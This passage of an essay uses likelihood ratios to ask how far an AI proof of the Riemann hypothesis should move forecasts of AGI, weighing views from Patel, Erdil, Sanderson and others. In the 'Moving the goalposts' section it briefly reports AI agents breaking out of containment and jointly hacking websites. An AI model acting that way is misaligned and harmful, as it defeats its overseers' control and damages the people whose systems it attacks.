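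People had indeed named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, and that in such a world jobs for mathematicians would be "the least of our problems". P versus NP was another candidate. Häggström remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as a further example of the Riemann hypothesis being named, then found that Alexander had written about P versus NP. If solving either problem would have counted as the warning, AI had more than one chance to trigger it. This weakens Yudkowsky's point only slightly, because there were still only a few candidates.

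A larger difficulty is the lack of past cases. Miners knew from experience that they could trust a canary, but forecasters have never been able to observe whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis tends to come shortly before dangerous AI. They therefore have to base the ratio on an argument about how the proof is connected with AGI.

Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should extend to AI research, since it also has definite tests. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium is not an immediate danger, but the process that made it may be able to go further. With real uranium we know that it can, because the same machines can continue the enrichment and most of the work is done by 15%. But nobody knows how much of the work of making AGI is done when an AI can prove great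 theorems.

One reply is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than people thought. Mathematicians' failure to prove it for 167 years shows only that it was hard for them. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, who accepts this point but adds that radically more efficient ways to build AI might also be easier to find than expected. Soares's answer is good if experts tend to overestimate how hard unsolved problems are. It is less persuasive if the Riemann hypothesis suited AI for reasons that don't apply to AI research, such as the huge written record of number theory and a checker that is almost never wrong.

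A human attempt may help settle how hard the hypothesis was to prove. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a different possible proof, in a manuscript of about 900 pages. He says it has many problems and is far from ready. If it turns out to be correct, one person could have proved the hypothesis using existing mathematics, and an AI proof would have been fairly likely even if AGI were still decades away.

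### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will soon automate AI research. A week before the Riemann proof, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He expects this to speed up progress so much that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

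Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving clearly stated problems than at finding new theories. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

He also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture partly because working on it may lead to a new theory. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method produces a better model or makes training cheaper, and they can use it without understanding why it works. Patel cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already seen that attention, a way for a model to relate distant parts of a text, made it easier to split training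 across many processors. An AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. On this view, an AI that knows the whole literature and tries combinations without getting tired could make a lot of progress without a deep new idea.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation group that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was making progress on clearly defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reports that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

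A definite test can still be expensive. Lean can check a proof for very little money, but the only sure way to find out whether an idea improves a leading model is to train one with it, which is extremely expensive. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who doubts that AGI is near, makes this point in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow researcher Abram Demski. Companies do many small training runs and only a few large ones, so they mostly find the improvements that show up in small models. Demski replies that making AI more capable is still relatively easy, because researchers can try things and see what works.

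Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI may speed up AI research but doubts that the process will run away. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published a week after the Riemann proof, records his conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

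Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI companies have a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data from the real world. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently, which produces even better AI, and the cycle continues until a decade of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this. He could be impressed by the Riemann proof and still keep a late median forecast, because the proof is little evidence of how far such a cycle could go before improvements ran out.

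Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are closer than they may sound. They correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and even odds, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would bring Erdil to 50%. Both men agree that the gap is not huge and that either probability is high enough to require serious preparation.

### Moving the goalposts

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accuses many sceptics of changing the test whenever AI passes it. He recalls that around 2006 even his most cautious colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment, worked together to hack websites and solved Millennium problems. By September 2026 all of this had happened. As a test of honesty, Aaronson proposes asking whether the recent news, if sent back 20 years, would have looked like the beginning of a singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition.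 He is sure he would have said yes.

In Bayesian terms, Aaronson is asking people to use the ratio they would have chosen before knowing the result. This is good advice, because anyone who reduces the ratio after every success will never change their mind. Kelvin had a similar worry in 2023 and asked people who disagreed to state their views before the olympiad, so that the result could surprise them.

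There are also good reasons to change a test. After Deep Blue, for example, it would have been foolish to keep treating chess as a test of general intelligence. Someone in 2006 who imagined an AI solving a Millennium problem probably imagined that it could also do most office work. To be fair, anyone telling that person about the breakthrough would have to mention that the AI often could not. The forecaster should count the success in mathematics as evidence that AGI is near and the failures elsewhere as evidence that it is not.

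Patel admits to moving the goalposts. Two or three years earlier, he had asked why language models, with information from so many fields, could not connect facts from different ones to make discoveries. By June 2026, he thought they had begun to do so in mathematics, and he suggested two harder tests: posing interesting problems and inventing concepts that create or unify fields. Adding harder tests is reasonable as long as he also counts the one that AI has passed. Demski warns Benson-Tilsen about the opposite habit of picking whatever AI hasn't done yet and declaring it fundamental.

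### Joining two fields or building a new one

The ratio also depends on the kind of proof. As Sanderson argued before the Riemann proof, a proof that connects known fields is weaker evidence of general ability than one that builds a new theory.

Sanderson's example of a connection is a conversation between the number theorist Hugh Montgomery and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Montgomery had found a formula for how the zeros of the zeta function are spaced. Dyson recognised it from the study of random matrices, large tables of random numbers that physicists use to describe the energy levels of atomic nuclei. Nobody knows whether this link could lead to a proof. But a language model is trained on text about both number theory and nuclear physics, so it could notice such a resemblance without two experts having to meet. Sanderson thinks this skill is very different from what most office work requires.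 When an AI edits video badly, for example, it is rarely because it failed to connect two distant fields.

Sanderson compares a new theory to a mountain, by which he means a body of ideas that shows people the right way to think about a subject. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected two such theories, elliptic curves and modular forms, but mathematicians had to develop both before anyone could ask how they were related.

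The same theorem can have both kinds of proof. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives the example of the uniformization theorem, which implies that one can stretch or shrink any smooth surface, without changing its angles, until it curves by the same amount everywhere. The classical proof uses the theory of complex numbers. A later proof treats curvature as the solution of an equation. This approach also suggested what to look for in higher dimensions, and mathematicians later took it much further to prove the Poincaré conjecture. An AI that found the later proof would have shown more than one that found the classical proof.

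Writing in October, before the Riemann proof, Klainerman says an AI might settle a conjecture by finding a new concept, by greatly extending existing methods or by carrying out calculations that nobody could do before. He regards all three as achievements, but thinks they give different grounds for predicting what AI will do next. He sees no evidence yet that AI can invent new theories, and is sceptical that AGI is near.

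By Sanderson's standard, the Riemann proof so far looks more like a connection than a new mountain, because it adapts Stepanov's older argument with mostly known tools. The connection was not entirely Claude's, because Alpöge chose which ideas to combine.

This judgment is provisional, because nobody has a proper explanation of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may still contain a new theory.

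Benson-Tilsen uses a similar criterion to Sanderson's. He said in 2025 that he would expect AGI much sooner if he saw language models creating interesting new concepts. He would also be impressed if a model came up with an old concept without learning it from people, such as Cantor's diagonal argument, which proves that no list can contain every infinite decimal. Given any list, one can write down a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list. A model may repeat this argument from memory, but inventing it without having read anything similar would mean finding a new way to think about infinity.

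His standard for AGI is also very high. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines it as something that affects the world the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using what it learns to make powerful technology. He gave less than a 4% chance that the kind of work done at OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030. Someone who started from 4% and accepted a likelihood ratio of ten for the Riemann proof would end up at 29%. Two people who agree about the strength of the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether AGI is likely soon, because they started from different probabilities.

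A forecaster has to consider both Sanderson's distinction, which concerns what a proof reveals about an AI's general ability, and Patel's argument, which concerns what the AI can do next. Patel's argument applies even if the Riemann proof only joined old ideas, because joining old ideas may be enough to improve AI. The proof's direct evidence of general ability is modest so far and may justify a ratio of about two, as Christiano chose for olympiad gold. A ratio close to ten is justified only if Patel and Yudkowsky are right that the same skills will transform AI research.

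### What would raise or lower the ratio?

The ratio should rise if mathematicians simplify the Riemann proof and find a new theory in it that works on other problems. It should fall if the proof shrinks to a clever combination of known results, or if Masullo's proof is correct. The Lean proof has already become much shorter, so whether it contains a new theory may become clear within months.

An AI-devised definition or theory that mathematicians adopted would be even stronger evidence. Sanderson doubts that a benchmark could ever measure this, because the quality of a conjecture can't be scored. He expects the first sign to be a change in how mathematicians talk about AI. They now mostly describe using it to solve their problems, and he would take notice if they began to say that a conversation with a model had helped them decide what to study.

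The most useful evidence for testing Patel's argument would come from inside AI companies. If AI found much more efficient training methods while the supply of computing power stayed the same, and the AI trained with those methods found further ones at least as quickly, Erdil's main reason for doubt would disappear. If the easy improvements ran out after one or two rounds, mathematical breakthroughs would be weaker evidence that AGI was near. Spending on AI is a poor substitute for this evidence because it doesn't measure how much researchers discover. For example, Patel reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 of AI use a day over the summer of 2026.

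Progress outside mathematics matters too. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If the models that prove the next great theorems can also do these things, mathematical breakthroughs will look more like a sign of general progress. But if AI settles P versus NP and still can't fold laundry or finish most freelance projects, a forecaster should treat the next famous theorem as evidence mainly about mathematics.
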